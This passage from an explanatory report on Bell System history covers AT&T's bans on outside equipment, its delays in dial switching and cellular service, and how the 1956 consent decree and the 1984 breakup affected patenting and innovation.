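Privacy was a legitimate concern, since many people would not want a stranger to record them secretly. But AT&T went well beyond addressing it when it stopped its own research and for years prohibited other companies' answering machines. Recording History reports that in 1936 AT&T instead introduced equipment for live answering services, in which an operator took down the message. This was hardly more private than a machine. In 1947 the FCC found a narrower solution for conversations, allowing people to record interstate calls if a regular beep warned the speakers. AT&T began to offer answering machines in the early 1950s, about 17 years after the trial at Bell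 Labs.

The "60 years" in Wu's title refers to how long Hickman's work stayed hidden in the archives. Wu goes too far in listing optical fiber and mobile telephones among the technologies that AT&T suppressed or failed to market for years. AT&T was testing fiber with customers seven years after Corning made the first practical glass, and much of the delay in mobile telephony had other causes.

#### Hush-A-Phone and Carterfone

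AT&T also used its ban on outside equipment against devices that posed little or no danger. The Hush-A-Phone was a cup with no electrical parts that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not hear the conversation. After AT&T told customers they could not use it, the manufacturer complained to the FCC in 1948.

The FCC took until 1955 to decide, and it sided with AT&T. It accepted that the cup made a speaker's voice quieter and less clear to the person at the other end. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in 1956, pointing out that a customer could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. The court held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that benefited them and did not harm the public.

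AT&T interpreted the ruling narrowly and kept most of the ban. The next major challenge came from Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman whose Carterfone connected two-way radios to the telephone network. An operator at the base station placed an ordinary telephone handset in a cradle, and sound passed between the handset and the radio without a wire connecting them. This let a worker in a remote oil field talk to anyone with a telephone. Carter sold about 3,500 Carterfones between 1959 and 1966, while AT&T warned customers not to use them. He sued, the court referred the question to the FCC, and in June 1968 the FCC struck down AT&T's rule as unreasonable.

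#### Could one faulty telephone harm the network?

AT&T's defense was that customers shared the network, so one person's faulty equipment could harm others. It gave several examples:

- A dangerous voltage on the line could injure a repair worker.
- A signal that was too strong could leak into other people's calls.
- Incorrect control signals could misdirect calls or interfere with billing.

These problems were hard to rule out. A customer who bought a cheap telephone might not notice the noise it caused on a neighbor's line, and would then have little reason to buy a better one. That is a good argument for some kind of rule. In 1970 a National Academy of Sciences panel studied the question for the FCC and agreed that uncontrolled connections could cause harm, but it concluded that technical standards and a certification program could protect the network.

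After Carterfone, AT&T at first allowed outside equipment only through a protective device that customers had to rent from the telephone company. In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration program that let customers plug equipment directly into the network once its manufacturer had shown that it stayed within technical limits. The program survived a court challenge in 1977. Customers connected millions of telephones, answering machines and modems, and the widespread damage that AT&T had warned about did not occur.

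This shows that a complete ban was unnecessary. It does not prove that the risks were imaginary, because the registered equipment had to meet standards. There was much earlier evidence that a ban was unnecessary. Many independent telephone companies bought their equipment from manufacturers other than Western Electric, and their customers had exchanged calls with Bell customers for decades. The comparison is imperfect, since trained telephone workers installed and maintained that equipment.

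AT&T could have proposed a certification program itself, but as the National Research Council notes, it kept the ban until the government forced a change. The ban also protected Western Electric's sales and the operating companies' income from renting telephones. Given this financial interest and AT&T's eight-year fight over a cup, it is hard to accept that preventing harm to the network was the main reason for the policy.

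### Operators, old exchanges and sunk capital

AT&T took nearly six decades to replace manual telephone exchanges with dial service. In a manual exchange, an operator connected each call by plugging a cord into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, and a few independent companies soon adopted it. The Bell System installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

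*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why this took so long. AT&T had plenty of capital, its own equipment manufacturer and detailed knowledge of the technology. In the early 1900s, its tests showed that automatic switching was neither much cheaper nor better than manual service. Engineers kept testing, and by 1917 they recommended automatic switching for large cities, where they expected it to cut the number of operators needed by 70% to 80%.

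Part of the explanation is that operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped people who did not know a number. To replace them, AT&T had to change telephones, directories, buildings, accounting and customers' habits. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, but a dial had only numbers. AT&T therefore printed letters beside the numbers so that customers could dial the first letters of the exchange's name.

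Feigenbaum and Gross use a mathematical model to show why a partial change can lose money. For example, if an automatic switch saves 10 cents in wages on each call, but using it with a billing system designed for operators adds 12 cents in billing costs, the company loses 2 cents a call until it changes the billing system too. In the model, automation becomes profitable only when the company can change enough related tasks, or when better switches increase the savings.

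The size of the exchange also mattered. With n customers, the number of possible connections between pairs is:

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

An exchange area with 1,000 customers has about 500,000 possible connections, and one with 45,000 has about a billion. Manual service became much more complicated as cities grew, so automation saved the most money in large cities. Feigenbaum and Gross used old newspapers and company records to find the dates when cities converted to dial service. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least some dial service, but only 7% of those outside the largest 500 did.

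This explains quite well the order in which AT&T converted its exchanges, but it leaves out one benefit of automation. Some early independent companies installed Strowger's switches in small rural exchanges, where it was difficult to pay an operator to work all night. These exchanges saved relatively little on wages, but their customers gained 24-hour service. A competitor might have offered the same improvement in some of the small towns where AT&T waited to automate.

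Feigenbaum and Gross leave open how much monopoly contributed to the delay. They point out that Britain replaced its manual exchanges between 1912 and 1976 and Australia between 1912 and 1991, so AT&T was not unusually slow. But state monopolies ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison cannot show how quickly competing companies would have acted. Competition could have slowed automation by dividing customers among several companies, each with less to gain from an expensive switch. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a study of cement plants that found a similar effect.

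Caution played a small part in the delay at first, when AT&T waited for automatic switches to match operators' speed and accuracy, but it explains little of the delay in the six decades after 1919.

#### Equipment that lasted for decades

Long equipment lives also slowed later changes. The Bell Laboratories Record estimated that a switching design stayed current for 10 to 15 years, but exchanges built to that design could remain in service much longer. Regulators had a reason to favor long depreciation periods, because they kept annual charges down.

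Suppose an exchange costs $4 million and regulators spread the cost over 40 years, or $100,000 a year. After 15 years, customers have paid $1.5 million and $2.5 million remains. If the company replaces the exchange then, either customers must pay for equipment they no longer use or shareholders must take a loss. A new competitor, with no old exchange to pay for, could set prices based on the cost of new equipment and force the older company to accept the loss. A monopolist could avoid the problem by keeping the old exchange until it was paid off.

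Waiting was not necessarily wasteful. The money spent on an old exchange was gone either way, so replacing it saved resources only if the full cost of a new exchange was less than the cost of continuing to run the old one. Keister and colleagues took the gradual approach for granted. They designed No. 1 ESS to work with the many older exchanges already in service, and ruled out modifying those exchanges to suit the new one.

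Like dial service, the new system was poorly suited to small towns. The designers wanted it to be economical for exchanges with as few as 4,000 or 5,000 lines, but three-quarters of Bell's exchange buildings served fewer than 3,000. Bell replaced its older exchanges gradually, mainly because of cost. By May 1976, eleven years after Succasunna, more than 650 No. 1 ESS exchanges were in service, according to *Remreed Switching Networks for No. 1 and No. 1A ESS* (1976).

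### Waiting for the FCC

Cellular telephony took 36 years to get from a Bell Labs proposal to commercial service in the United States, and the FCC caused much of the delay. Early mobile telephones used one powerful transmitter to cover a whole city, so each radio channel could carry only one call at a time. As late as 1976, Bell's mobile service in New York had 12 channels for more than 500 customers.

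A cellular system divides a city into small areas called cells, each with its own low-power transmitter. Cells that are far enough apart can use the same channel at the same time. With 12 channels and one transmitter, a city can have 12 calls at once. If the company divides the city into 70 cells and uses each channel in one cell out of every seven, each channel can carry 10 calls, for a total of 120. Smaller cells allow even more calls. The system must transfer a call from one cell to the next as the caller moves.

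The main steps were these:

- 1947: Douglas Ring, an engineer at Bell Labs, describes a cellular system in an internal memo. AT&T asks the FCC for more mobile frequencies.
- 1949: The FCC provides only a few channels and divides them between telephone companies and their smaller competitors.
- 1958: AT&T proposes a much larger mobile system at higher frequencies.
- 1968–1970: The FCC reopens the question and provisionally sets aside frequencies.
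- 1971: AT&T submits a detailed technical plan.
- 1977–1978: The FCC approves a trial in Chicago, and AT&T begins to serve customers there.
- 1979: Japan's telephone monopoly opens the first commercial cellular service, in Tokyo.
- 1981–1982: The FCC decides to license two companies in each area.
- October 1983: Commercial service begins in Chicago.

Neither AT&T nor the FCC was responsible for the whole 36-year delay. The 1947 proposal needed mobile radios that could change channels automatically and exchanges that could keep track of moving callers. Computer-controlled exchanges did not enter commercial service until 1965, and Bolter and colleagues say cellular telephony became technically feasible in the late 1960s. AT&T also had little reason to spend heavily on a system for which it had no frequencies. The FCC preferred to reserve a large part of the suitable spectrum for television,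 and the National Research Council describes the FCC's position before the 1970s as "years of resistance".

The FCC bears more of the responsibility for the period after 1971. AT&T had a detailed plan by then, but commercial service did not begin for almost twelve years. AT&T's monopoly indirectly caused part of this delay. Motorola, which made mobile radios, and the smaller mobile telephone companies objected to letting AT&T control the new market, and the FCC spent years deciding who should receive licenses before settling on two competing companies in each area. The Tokyo service shows that a monopoly could move faster when it had access to frequencies.

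### Picturephone: a launch that nobody was forcing

AT&T sometimes deployed new technology without waiting, even when no competitor was pressing it. On 30 June 1970 it introduced Picturephone, a video telephone, in Pittsburgh. The service started with 38 sets at eight companies. Each set cost $160 a month, well over $1,000 in today's money, and the price included only 30 minutes of calls.

No rival was close to offering a service like Picturephone, so AT&T could have kept testing it until it knew whether people wanted it. AT&T already had some reason to doubt that they did, because few people had used the public Picturephone booths it opened in three cities in 1964. But its executives predicted that a million sets would be in use by 1980. Picturephone never had more than about 500 subscribers, and AT&T withdrew it during the 1970s.

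The service was expensive because a video call used far more of the network's capacity than a voice call. As with any new network, the first customers also had few people to call. With 38 sets, only 703 connections were possible, including those between people in the same company.

Picturephone harmed nobody, so it provides little evidence about safety, but it weakens the claim that a firm without rivals will be patient. AT&T's engineers had spent years making the equipment work, but its managers introduced it before they had good evidence of demand. Bolter and colleagues write that before 1984, Bell often left the design of new services to engineers rather than people who understood the market, "sometimes with disastrous results". AT&T might also have learned what to expect if a competitor had tried a similar product first and failed.

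### How much of the delay was caution about harm?

Caution about harm explains most of the delay in putting transistors in transatlantic cables and a significant part of the delay in electronic switching. It played a small role in the early history of dial service, and its role in the ban on outside equipment is disputed. It explains very little of the delay in cellular telephony. The causes overlap too much for a reliable percentage, but caution probably accounts for well under half of the delay across these cases.

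The cases are also not a representative sample, because historians and lawyers have paid more attention to AT&T's disputes than to the many ordinary improvements it introduced without trouble. The Bell System's productivity grew rapidly after 1947, which suggests that it was not slow in everything.

AT&T was most careful when it would have to pay for a failure. It owned the ocean cable and the exchanges, and a serious fault in either would have been expensive and embarrassing. Its engineers had reason to prevent such faults because the company was responsible for the equipment, and they had time to do so because it was a monopoly. But when a new device threatened telephone revenue or Western Electric's sales, the monopoly also let managers delay it even if it was already safe enough to use.

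## What did the 1956 consent decree change?

The 1956 consent decree opened Bell's patents to other companies and confined AT&T largely to the regulated telephone business. AT&T kept its monopoly, and telephone customers kept paying for Bell Labs. Over the next few years other inventors built on Bell's patents more often than they otherwise would have, mostly in industries where AT&T did not compete.

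### From the lawsuit to the settlement

On 14 January 1949 the Department of Justice sued AT&T and Western Electric for monopolizing the market for telephone equipment. AT&T's operating companies bought from Western Electric under exclusive contracts, and the government said AT&T also refused to license patents to competitors. Watzinger and colleagues cite a 1934 FCC investigation, which found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of the inventions.

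The government asked the court to:

- separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing manufacturers;
- make AT&T the sole owner of Bell Labs;
- make AT&T buy equipment through competitive bidding;
- make AT&T license its patents to everyone for reasonable royalties.

Under this plan, Bell Labs would have stayed with the telephone company but would no longer have shared an owner with the factories that built its designs.

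The Department of Defense opposed the split because it relied on the Bell System for weapons research. The Bell System had missile and radar contracts, and by then it also ran Sandia, a major nuclear weapons laboratory.

AT&T encouraged this opposition. When Judge Greene (1983) considered the later breakup in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, he wrote that Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Labs, had met the Secretary of Defense on 28 February 1952 to ask for help in suspending the earlier suit until the Korean War ended. According to Greene, the Attorney General refused, but Watzinger and colleagues write that AT&T got the delay it wanted. The court's records list almost no activity between late 1951 and 1956.

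The Eisenhower administration, which took office in 1953, was more sympathetic to AT&T. That June the new Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, spoke with AT&T's general counsel. According to the counsel's memo, Brownell said that AT&T could easily find practices to give up "with no real injury" to its business. The Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, then sent Brownell a letter, which AT&T had written for him, warning that separating Western Electric from the company would harm the country's vital interests.

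In mid-1954 AT&T offered compulsory licensing of its patents as its main concession. The Department of Justice accepted the general outline in December 1955. A judge approved the decree on 24 January 1956 after a brief hearing, without any witness having testified in the case.

Investors seem to have expected a mild settlement. By early 1954, when AT&T and the government were discussing terms, AT&T's shares had gained about 11% relative to other large companies' shares. The decree had little further effect on the price. A congressional subcommittee investigated the settlement and in 1959 called it "devoid of merit", mainly because Western Electric remained the Bell System's exclusive supplier.

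### What the decree required

The decree gave any applicant free use of Bell's 7,820 existing patents, which made up 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. Bell had previously charged royalties of 1% to 6% of the net sales price, with lower rates for companies that offered their own patents in return. GE, Westinghouse and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) could not use the new terms, because they had exchanged patent rights with Bell since 1932.

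Free access was temporary, since a patent lasted 17 years and the freely licensed ones had an average of seven and a half years left. Bell had to license later patents to anyone who applied, but could charge reasonable royalties. Some accounts of the decree, including Greene's, mention these royalties but not the free licenses.

A patent often omits details that a manufacturer needs, so the decree also required Bell to supply drawings and specifications to American licensees for a reasonable charge. Judge Biunno (1981), in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, summarizes this and the decree's other terms, including those that limited AT&T's business:

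- AT&T could provide only communications services whose prices were subject to public regulation. The exceptions included government work, advertising in telephone directories and services incidental to its main business.
- Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment that Bell companies used. The exceptions included equipment for the government and the artificial larynx, a device that helps people speak after losing their voice box.
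- Neither company could buy another manufacturer of telephone equipment without the court's permission.

Stanley Barnes, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that confining Bell to a regulated market would be enough to keep it from charging excessive prices or excluding other suppliers. This made some sense, because a company that sells only regulated services has fewer chances to make telephone customers pay for ventures in other markets. But his argument relied on regulators to control Western Electric, and they had no power to set its prices.

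### Did free patents lead to more inventions?

Watzinger and colleagues tested this by counting how often later patents cited Bell's. Inventors normally have to cite an earlier patent they build on, even if it is free to use, so citations give a rough measure of how much later invention built on Bell's patents.

Patents usually receive fewer citations as they age, so simply comparing citation counts before and after 1956 would be misleading. The researchers instead compared each Bell patent with other companies' patents that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations before 1949. They used only Bell patents published before the government sued, in case the suit changed what Bell chose to patent. This gave them 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 control patents.

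The effect of the decree is then the difference between two changes:

effect = (change in citations to Bell patents) − (change in citations to control patents)

The estimates in the 2017 working paper imply these averages, leaving out citations that companies made to their own patents:

| Citations a year per 100 patents | 1949–1954 | 1955–1960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 17.9 | 13.5 | −4.4 |
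| Control patents | 18.3 | 11.9 | −6.4 |

If Bell's patents had followed the same trend as the controls, they would have received 11.5 citations a year per 100 patents in the second period. They received 13.5, which is 17% more. The estimate is not very precise, and the usual margin of error runs from roughly 7% to 28%. Across all 7,820 patents, the difference is about 940 extra citations over six years.

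The journal version that Watzinger and colleagues published in 2020 also finds a lasting increase in innovation, but it differs slightly from the working paper on timing and value. In the working paper, citations begin to rise in 1955, a year before the decree, which the researchers attribute to its terms already becoming known. Bell had also begun to delay its pending patents, apparently so that they would be published too late for free licensing. In the journal version, the rise begins in 1956, according to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021). The additional patents are valued at up to $5.8 billion, compared with $5.7 billion in the working paper. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that nobody would have made the later inventions without free access to Bell's patents.

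In *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021) repeated the journal version's comparison without the transistor patents. Their figures imply an increase of about 17%, similar to the other two estimates.

Two further tests in the working paper make it more likely that the decree caused the rise. GE, RCA, Westinghouse and the equipment maker ITT already had access to Bell's patents, so the decree gave them nothing new. If Bell's technology had simply become more useful in the mid-1950s, these four companies should have cited it more too, but they did not. The researchers also checked whether the rise came from scientists who left Bell and took its ideas with them. Citations from former Bell inventors and their collaborators fell, while citations from everyone else rose.

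Young and small companies, together with individual inventors, accounted for about 70% of the increase. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with 6% for larger and older companies, and the 6% is too small to distinguish from chance. One likely reason is that Bell had preferred to exchange patents before the decree. Large companies could usually make a deal with Bell, but new companies had few patents to offer.

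The working paper also finds that patent applications grew about 25% more in narrow fields of technology where Bell had at least one newly free patent than in similar fields where it had none. This is weaker evidence than the citations, because the fields with Bell patents were already much more active and their lead began to widen in 1953, before anyone could have known the terms of the decree. Transistor licensing explains part of the early growth, but the increase remains when the researchers leave out computer patents.

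### Why telephone equipment gained so little

The government had sued to open the market for telephone equipment, but most of the benefit went to other industries. About 58% of Bell's patents had their main use outside telecommunications, partly because of its military work and basic research. Watzinger and colleagues sorted the later patents by how likely companies were to use them in making telephone equipment. Almost all the extra citations to Bell's patents came from patents unrelated to telephone equipment, in fields such as measuring instruments, audio and video equipment, and motor vehicles.

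They attribute this to foreclosure. A small company that used a free Bell patent to design a better telephone in 1957 would have saved a royalty of perhaps 5%, but Bell's ban on outside equipment would still have kept the company from selling to most of the country. A witness told Congress that a license was useless with "no market in which you can sell the product". Barnes himself had called licensing "only good window dressing" in 1954 because Western Electric was already so far ahead.

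The researchers found no slowdown in telephone technology, since Bell itself continued to patent new telephone inventions. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the field had few good ideas left to patent.

There is good evidence that telecommunications contributed little of the total gain from the decree, but weaker evidence that the decree had no effect there. The finding of no effect rests mainly on the number of extra citations rather than the percentage increase. Young and small inventors in telecommunications made 0.3 extra citations a year per 100 Bell patents, compared with 1.1 in other fields. But the telecommunications inventors would have made only about 0.9 without the decree, so their citations rose by about a third, roughly the same percentage as elsewhere. The increase of 0.3 is small enough that it could be due to chance. The comparison of patent applications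 also shows some growth in telecommunications, with about half as many extra applications per field as in other industries.

In every industry, citations also miss inventions that nobody patented, products that used Bell's designs without changing them, and lower prices for customers. Patent examiners add some citations for work that the inventor never used. Free licensing could also have made companies more willing to admit using Bell's ideas. The test with GE and the other three companies cannot rule this out, because those companies already had permission and so had no reason to hide their use.

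### How Bell Labs responded

Bell Labs kept growing after the decree. According to Watzinger and colleagues, its staff grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965. AT&T's reported spending on research and development stayed at about 0.5% of its operating revenue from 1949 to 1960, while that revenue more than doubled. Bell's patent applications did not quite keep pace with those of other companies in the same fields.

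Bell built less on the patents it had given up. It was expected to cite them about 1.9 times a year per 100 patents, but it cited them about 0.6 fewer times, a drop of nearly a third. This drop was small compared with the 2.0 extra citations from other companies.

The researchers link AT&T's limited response to rate-of-return regulation. AT&T still recovered most of its research costs through telephone rates, and it could charge about the same royalties on new patents as before. The researchers would be surprised if other companies responded as mildly.

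The decree had a clearer effect on what Bell Labs studied. Before 1956, a discovery outside communications might have led AT&T into a new business. Afterwards, AT&T could profit from such a discovery mainly by using it in the telephone network or licensing it. The share of Bell's patents related to communications rose, which suggests that managers moved research toward the business AT&T was allowed to keep. New opportunities in telephone technology may also explain some of this shift, and no one can observe what Bell would have studied without the decree.

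### Sharing the transistor

Bell began to license the transistor, its best-known invention, before the decree. In September 1951, while the antitrust suit was still open, it showed its transistor work to military engineers and their contractors. In April 1952 it held a nine-day course for more than 100 people from about 40 companies, which included a visit to Western Electric's transistor factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania. Bell later published the course material, which engineers called "Ma Bell's cookbook".

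More than 30 companies then bought licenses on standard terms. Each paid $25,000 in advance, which counted toward its later royalties. In 1953 Bell cut the royalty from 5% of the selling price to 2%. At the lower rate, a company that sold $2 million worth of transistors owed $40,000, or $15,000 beyond its advance. Makers of hearing aids paid no royalty, in honor of Alexander Graham Bell's work with deaf people.

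The buyers included Sony, then a struggling young firm, which took a license in 1953 and later sold more than 1.5 million pocket radios of a single model. The electronics company Centralab sent Jack Kilby to the course, and he later helped invent the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip.

AT&T had two reasons to be generous. High prices would have drawn attention to its market power while the government was trying to break it up. According to PBS's *Deciding to Share* (1999), Kelly also expected other laboratories to improve the transistor, and AT&T would benefit from those improvements as a large user. Without the lawsuit, the second reason would still have applied, but Watzinger and colleagues think Bell would probably have been less accommodating.

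Nagler and colleagues measured the effect by matching 72 transistor patents with similar patents from other companies. The two groups received similar numbers of citations before the 1952 course. From 1953 on, other inventors cited the transistor patents about 135% more than expected from the matched patents. Citations rose both within the transistor patents' own technology classes and in other classes, whereas the extra citations after the 1956 decree came mostly from the cited patents' own classes. Companies that attended the courses increased their citations especially strongly relative to their earlier patenting, but companies that had not attended accounted for most of the total increase.

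Making these patents free in 1956 produced no further rise. This suggests that a license on known terms, with help from Bell's engineers, mattered more than the last 2% of the price.

The 135% figure is much less certain than the direction of the effect. The 2017 working paper used a larger group of transistor-related patents and found an increase of 52%. The transistor was also so unusual that no control patent is closely comparable, and interest in it might have grown quickly under any licensing policy. Nagler and colleagues add that licensing may have made some inventions happen sooner rather than making them possible.

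### Unix and the ban on other businesses

The patent terms had little effect on Unix, because AT&T controlled it mainly through copyright, trade secrets and license contracts. Unix is an operating system, the basic software that runs a computer's other programs. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began writing it at Bell Labs in 1969, and by the mid-1970s universities were asking for copies.

AT&T's lawyers understood the decree to keep the company out of the software business, so it licensed Unix without advertising it, supporting it or promising to fix its faults. Universities paid only a small fee and received the source code, the form of a program that people can read and change. Users therefore fixed problems themselves and shared their fixes. Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, added so much that they began distributing their own version in the late 1970s.

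The ban was probably a major reason Unix spread this way, but not the only one. Unix also ran on fairly cheap computers, and its developers had rewritten it in a language that made it easier to move to new machines. No study comparable to the patent research estimates how far Unix would have spread if AT&T had been free to sell it.

As computers and telephones merged, it became harder to tell which businesses the decree permitted. In 1981 AT&T asked the court whether the decree allowed it to sell telephones and computer services through a separate subsidiary, as the FCC wanted. The Department of Justice said it did not, but Judge Biunno ruled for AT&T. He illustrated the difficulty with smoke alarms, saying the decree would let a telephone company sell one that called the fire station over its lines, but perhaps not one that only made a noise.

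The 1982 settlement removed the restriction, and AT&T began to market Unix commercially. AT&T's earlier openness with Unix had therefore depended at least partly on a rule that kept the company from selling it commercially.

### A public good or an undisturbed monopoly?

Some people, such as George Indig, quoted by PBS, see the decree as a bargain in which AT&T kept its laboratory and the world at large received "the fruit of those labors." Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, said that the 1949 suit allowed the independent semiconductor industry to get started. According to Watzinger and colleagues, the economists Peter Grindley and David Teece suggested that AT&T's licensing policy might have created more wealth than the Marshall Plan, the American program to rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War.

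Until they expired, the existing patents came close to what economists call a public good, something that many people can use at once and that nobody can easily keep from others. But companies still paid royalties on new inventions, and they often needed Bell's technical help to use them.

The opposing view is that AT&T gave up little it needed. It kept Western Electric, the local lines and its ban on outside equipment, and continued to exclude rivals into the 1970s. The 1959 congressional report took this position, and the small gain in telephone equipment mostly supports it.

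These views are compatible because they concern different markets. AT&T could not sell computers or radios, so it lost little when other companies used its patents to make them. It had more to lose in telephone equipment, but it controlled most of the customers and did not need patents to keep competitors out. The public-good view is therefore more convincing for electronics, and the critics' view for telephone equipment, the market the government had sued to open. Telephone customers paid for much of the research, yet a large part of the measured gain went to buyers of other products.

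The decree also separates two advantages a monopolist may have, a secure income and exclusive control of its inventions. AT&T lost much of its exclusive control and Bell Labs continued to grow, which is good evidence that the laboratory depended mainly on secure income. Outside inventors found uses for Bell's work that AT&T could not or did not pursue. Secure funding was enough to keep the research going, but wider use of the results also required a legal duty to share them, or at least the threat of one.

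Sharing patents did not give competitors access to telephone customers. On 20 November 1974 the government sued AT&T again, this time asking the court to separate the operating companies from the rest of the Bell System.

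## What did the 1984 breakup do to innovation in telecommunications?

After the breakup, American inventors patented more in telecommunications and tried a wider variety of approaches, and telephone companies quickly installed digital switches and optical fiber. The main study of the patents attributes an increase in patenting of about 19% to the breakup. Competition probably sped up deployment too, but equipment was also getting cheaper, so the effect of competition is hard to measure. Patent counts and deployment rates are weak evidence about long-term research.

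### The case and the settlement

In its 1974 suit, the Department of Justice accused the Bell System of foreclosing competition in three main ways: keeping rival long-distance carriers from connecting to its local lines, refusing to connect other manufacturers' equipment, and directing most of its own purchases to Western Electric.

The trial began in January 1981. The government presented close to a hundred witnesses over four months, and AT&T then asked the judge to dismiss the case. Greene (1981) refused that September in *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co*. He found that the evidence largely supported the charge about customers' equipment. The evidence indicated that AT&T had concluded within five years of the Carterfone ruling that a certification program was feasible, but had opposed one to protect its revenue and market position. Greene also thought that poor products or bad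 management might explain some competitors' troubles. His findings were provisional because AT&T had not yet presented its defense.

They never became final. William Baxter, who headed the antitrust division, resisted pressure from the Department of Defense and the Reagan administration and promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". He believed that regulation gives a company a reason to monopolize neighboring markets, so he wanted to separate regulated local service from everything else. AT&T agreed to the separation on 8 January 1982.

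On 1 January 1984 AT&T's local operating companies became seven independent regional companies. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. The regional companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their customers and could not manufacture equipment. They remained regulated monopolies in most local service, so the breakup brought competition mainly to long distance and equipment.

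### More patents, mostly from other companies

Watzinger and Schnitzer compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. They used the narrow groups into which patent offices sort inventions, and treated a group as related to telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. In digital transmission, for example, Bell had 22 patents on data-switching networks, so that group counted. It had only one on Morse code equipment, so that group went into the comparison set. The full sample had 232 Bell groups and 6,144 comparison groups across 75 broader fields.

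As in the study of the 1956 decree, they subtracted the change in the comparison groups from the change in the Bell groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Patenting in the two sets of groups followed nearly the same path from 1970 to 1981, then began to diverge soon after the settlement. Between 1982 and 1990, American inventors filed about 14.2 extra patents a year in each of the 75 fields, or 1,065 a year in total. This was 19.0% above the 1981 level, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.0% to 31.1%. The extra patents equaled about 2.6% of all patents granted to American inventors.

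Companies outside the Bell System produced the whole increase. About 63% of it came from companies and inventors that had patented something before 1981, and 51% from those already working in the same field. After the 1956 decree, young and small inventors had produced most of the gain. A likely reason for the difference is that the 1956 decree gave other companies access to Bell's patents but not its customers. The 1984 breakup let them sell to those customers, and firms that already knew the technology were probably the most ready to do so.

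Many of these firms were foreign. The increase was 22.1% when inventors from every country were counted, and Japanese inventors accounted for about two-fifths of it. The main estimate excludes foreign inventors because some of their patents probably covered technology that already existed abroad. The same opening also affected US trade in telecommunications equipment. In 1978 the country's exports exceeded its imports by $1.1 billion, but ten years later imports were $2.6 billion larger than exports.

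#### A wider variety of approaches

Watzinger and Schnitzer also counted, for each year, how many of the patent office's narrowest categories received at least one patent. In telephone exchanges, for example, automatic redialing and recording messages for absent subscribers are separate categories. After the breakup, the number of categories receiving patents rose by 7.0% relative to similar technologies, or by 8.9% excluding Bell's own patents.

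Some of this increase is automatic, because more patents will usually fill more categories even if inventors are no more original than before. The other measures point the same way but are not conclusive. New patents cited Bell's patents about a quarter less often. Their wording was 4.8% less similar to that of patents from the previous five years, which could be due to chance.

#### Bell's own patents

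A synthetic control estimate of what Bell would have patented without the breakup uses a weighted mix of other companies (49% IBM, 40% Kodak and 11% GE), chosen to match Bell's earlier record. Compared with this estimate, AT&T and the other successor companies together filed about 107 fewer patents a year, a shortfall equal to 24% of the Bell System's earlier average of about 450.

IBM is a slightly awkward comparison. The government dropped an antitrust suit against IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement, which may have given IBM its own reasons to patent more. If so, the comparison exaggerates Bell's decline.

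It is unclear whether Bell produced fewer important patents after the breakup. About 16 more a year ranked in the top tenth of their field by later citations, compared with an earlier average of 42.5. But a measure based on how the stock market reacted to each patent shows about 22 fewer important patents a year. The citation measure may be inflated because later inventors were filing more patents, which created more opportunities to cite Bell's. Competition may also have distorted the stock market measure, since it could have reduced the market value of a Bell patent without making the invention less useful.

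### How reliable is the 19% estimate?

Patent law was changing at the same time. In 1981 the Supreme Court allowed patents on some kinds of software, and in 1982 a new appeals court for patent cases opened, which may have encouraged companies to file more. The comparison removes any effect that was equally strong in both sets of technologies, but telecommunications companies might have responded to the legal changes more than others did.

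The researchers therefore also tracked spending at 78 companies outside the Bell System from 1976 to 1990. In telecommunications, research and development rose from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983. After subtracting the change in related industries, they estimated an increase of 1.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 2.9. This makes it unlikely that companies were just filing more patents for the same amount of work.

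The growth of computing is another possible explanation, since telephone switches were becoming computers. The table shows how the estimate changes when the researchers leave out patents that might reflect that growth, or when they classify technologies differently.

| Version of the test | Increase in patents |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 19.0% |
| Without Bell's own patents | 20.8% |
| Without software patents | 17.0% |
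| Without patents on data processing | 18.2% |
| Without either software or data patents | 16.1% |
| Without semiconductor patents | about 15% |
| With the older US patent classification and the same five-patent rule | close to zero |

Computing seems to explain only a small part of the increase. The researchers also repeated the test using the patents of foreign telephone equipment makers, such as Ericsson and Nokia, to identify telecommunications technologies. They found a similar rise, concentrated in the technologies those companies used most.

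The last row is harder to dismiss. Under the older classification, the estimate is positive when a single Bell patent is enough to include a technology, but it shrinks as the requirement becomes stricter. A real increase should not depend this much on how officials sort patents, and it should be largest where Bell was most active. RePEc, an index of economics papers, lists only the 2022 working-paper versions of Watzinger and Schnitzer's study, so no later version resolves the difference.

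The breakup's effects are also hard to separate from those of earlier reforms. The FCC had opened the market for customers' telephones in the 1970s, and new long-distance carriers were already operating. Patents in Bell's fields had not pulled ahead by 1981, which suggests that those reforms were not enough, but some of their effects may have taken longer to appear.

#### Standard Oil

Watzinger and Schnitzer ran a similar test on the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. Standard Oil had used its pipelines and its contracts with railroads to shut out other refiners, much as Bell used its local lines. The courts divided it into 34 companies. From 1913, patents grew faster in oil-related technologies than in similar technologies, with an average increase of 14.9% (95% confidence interval 5.3% to 24.6%).

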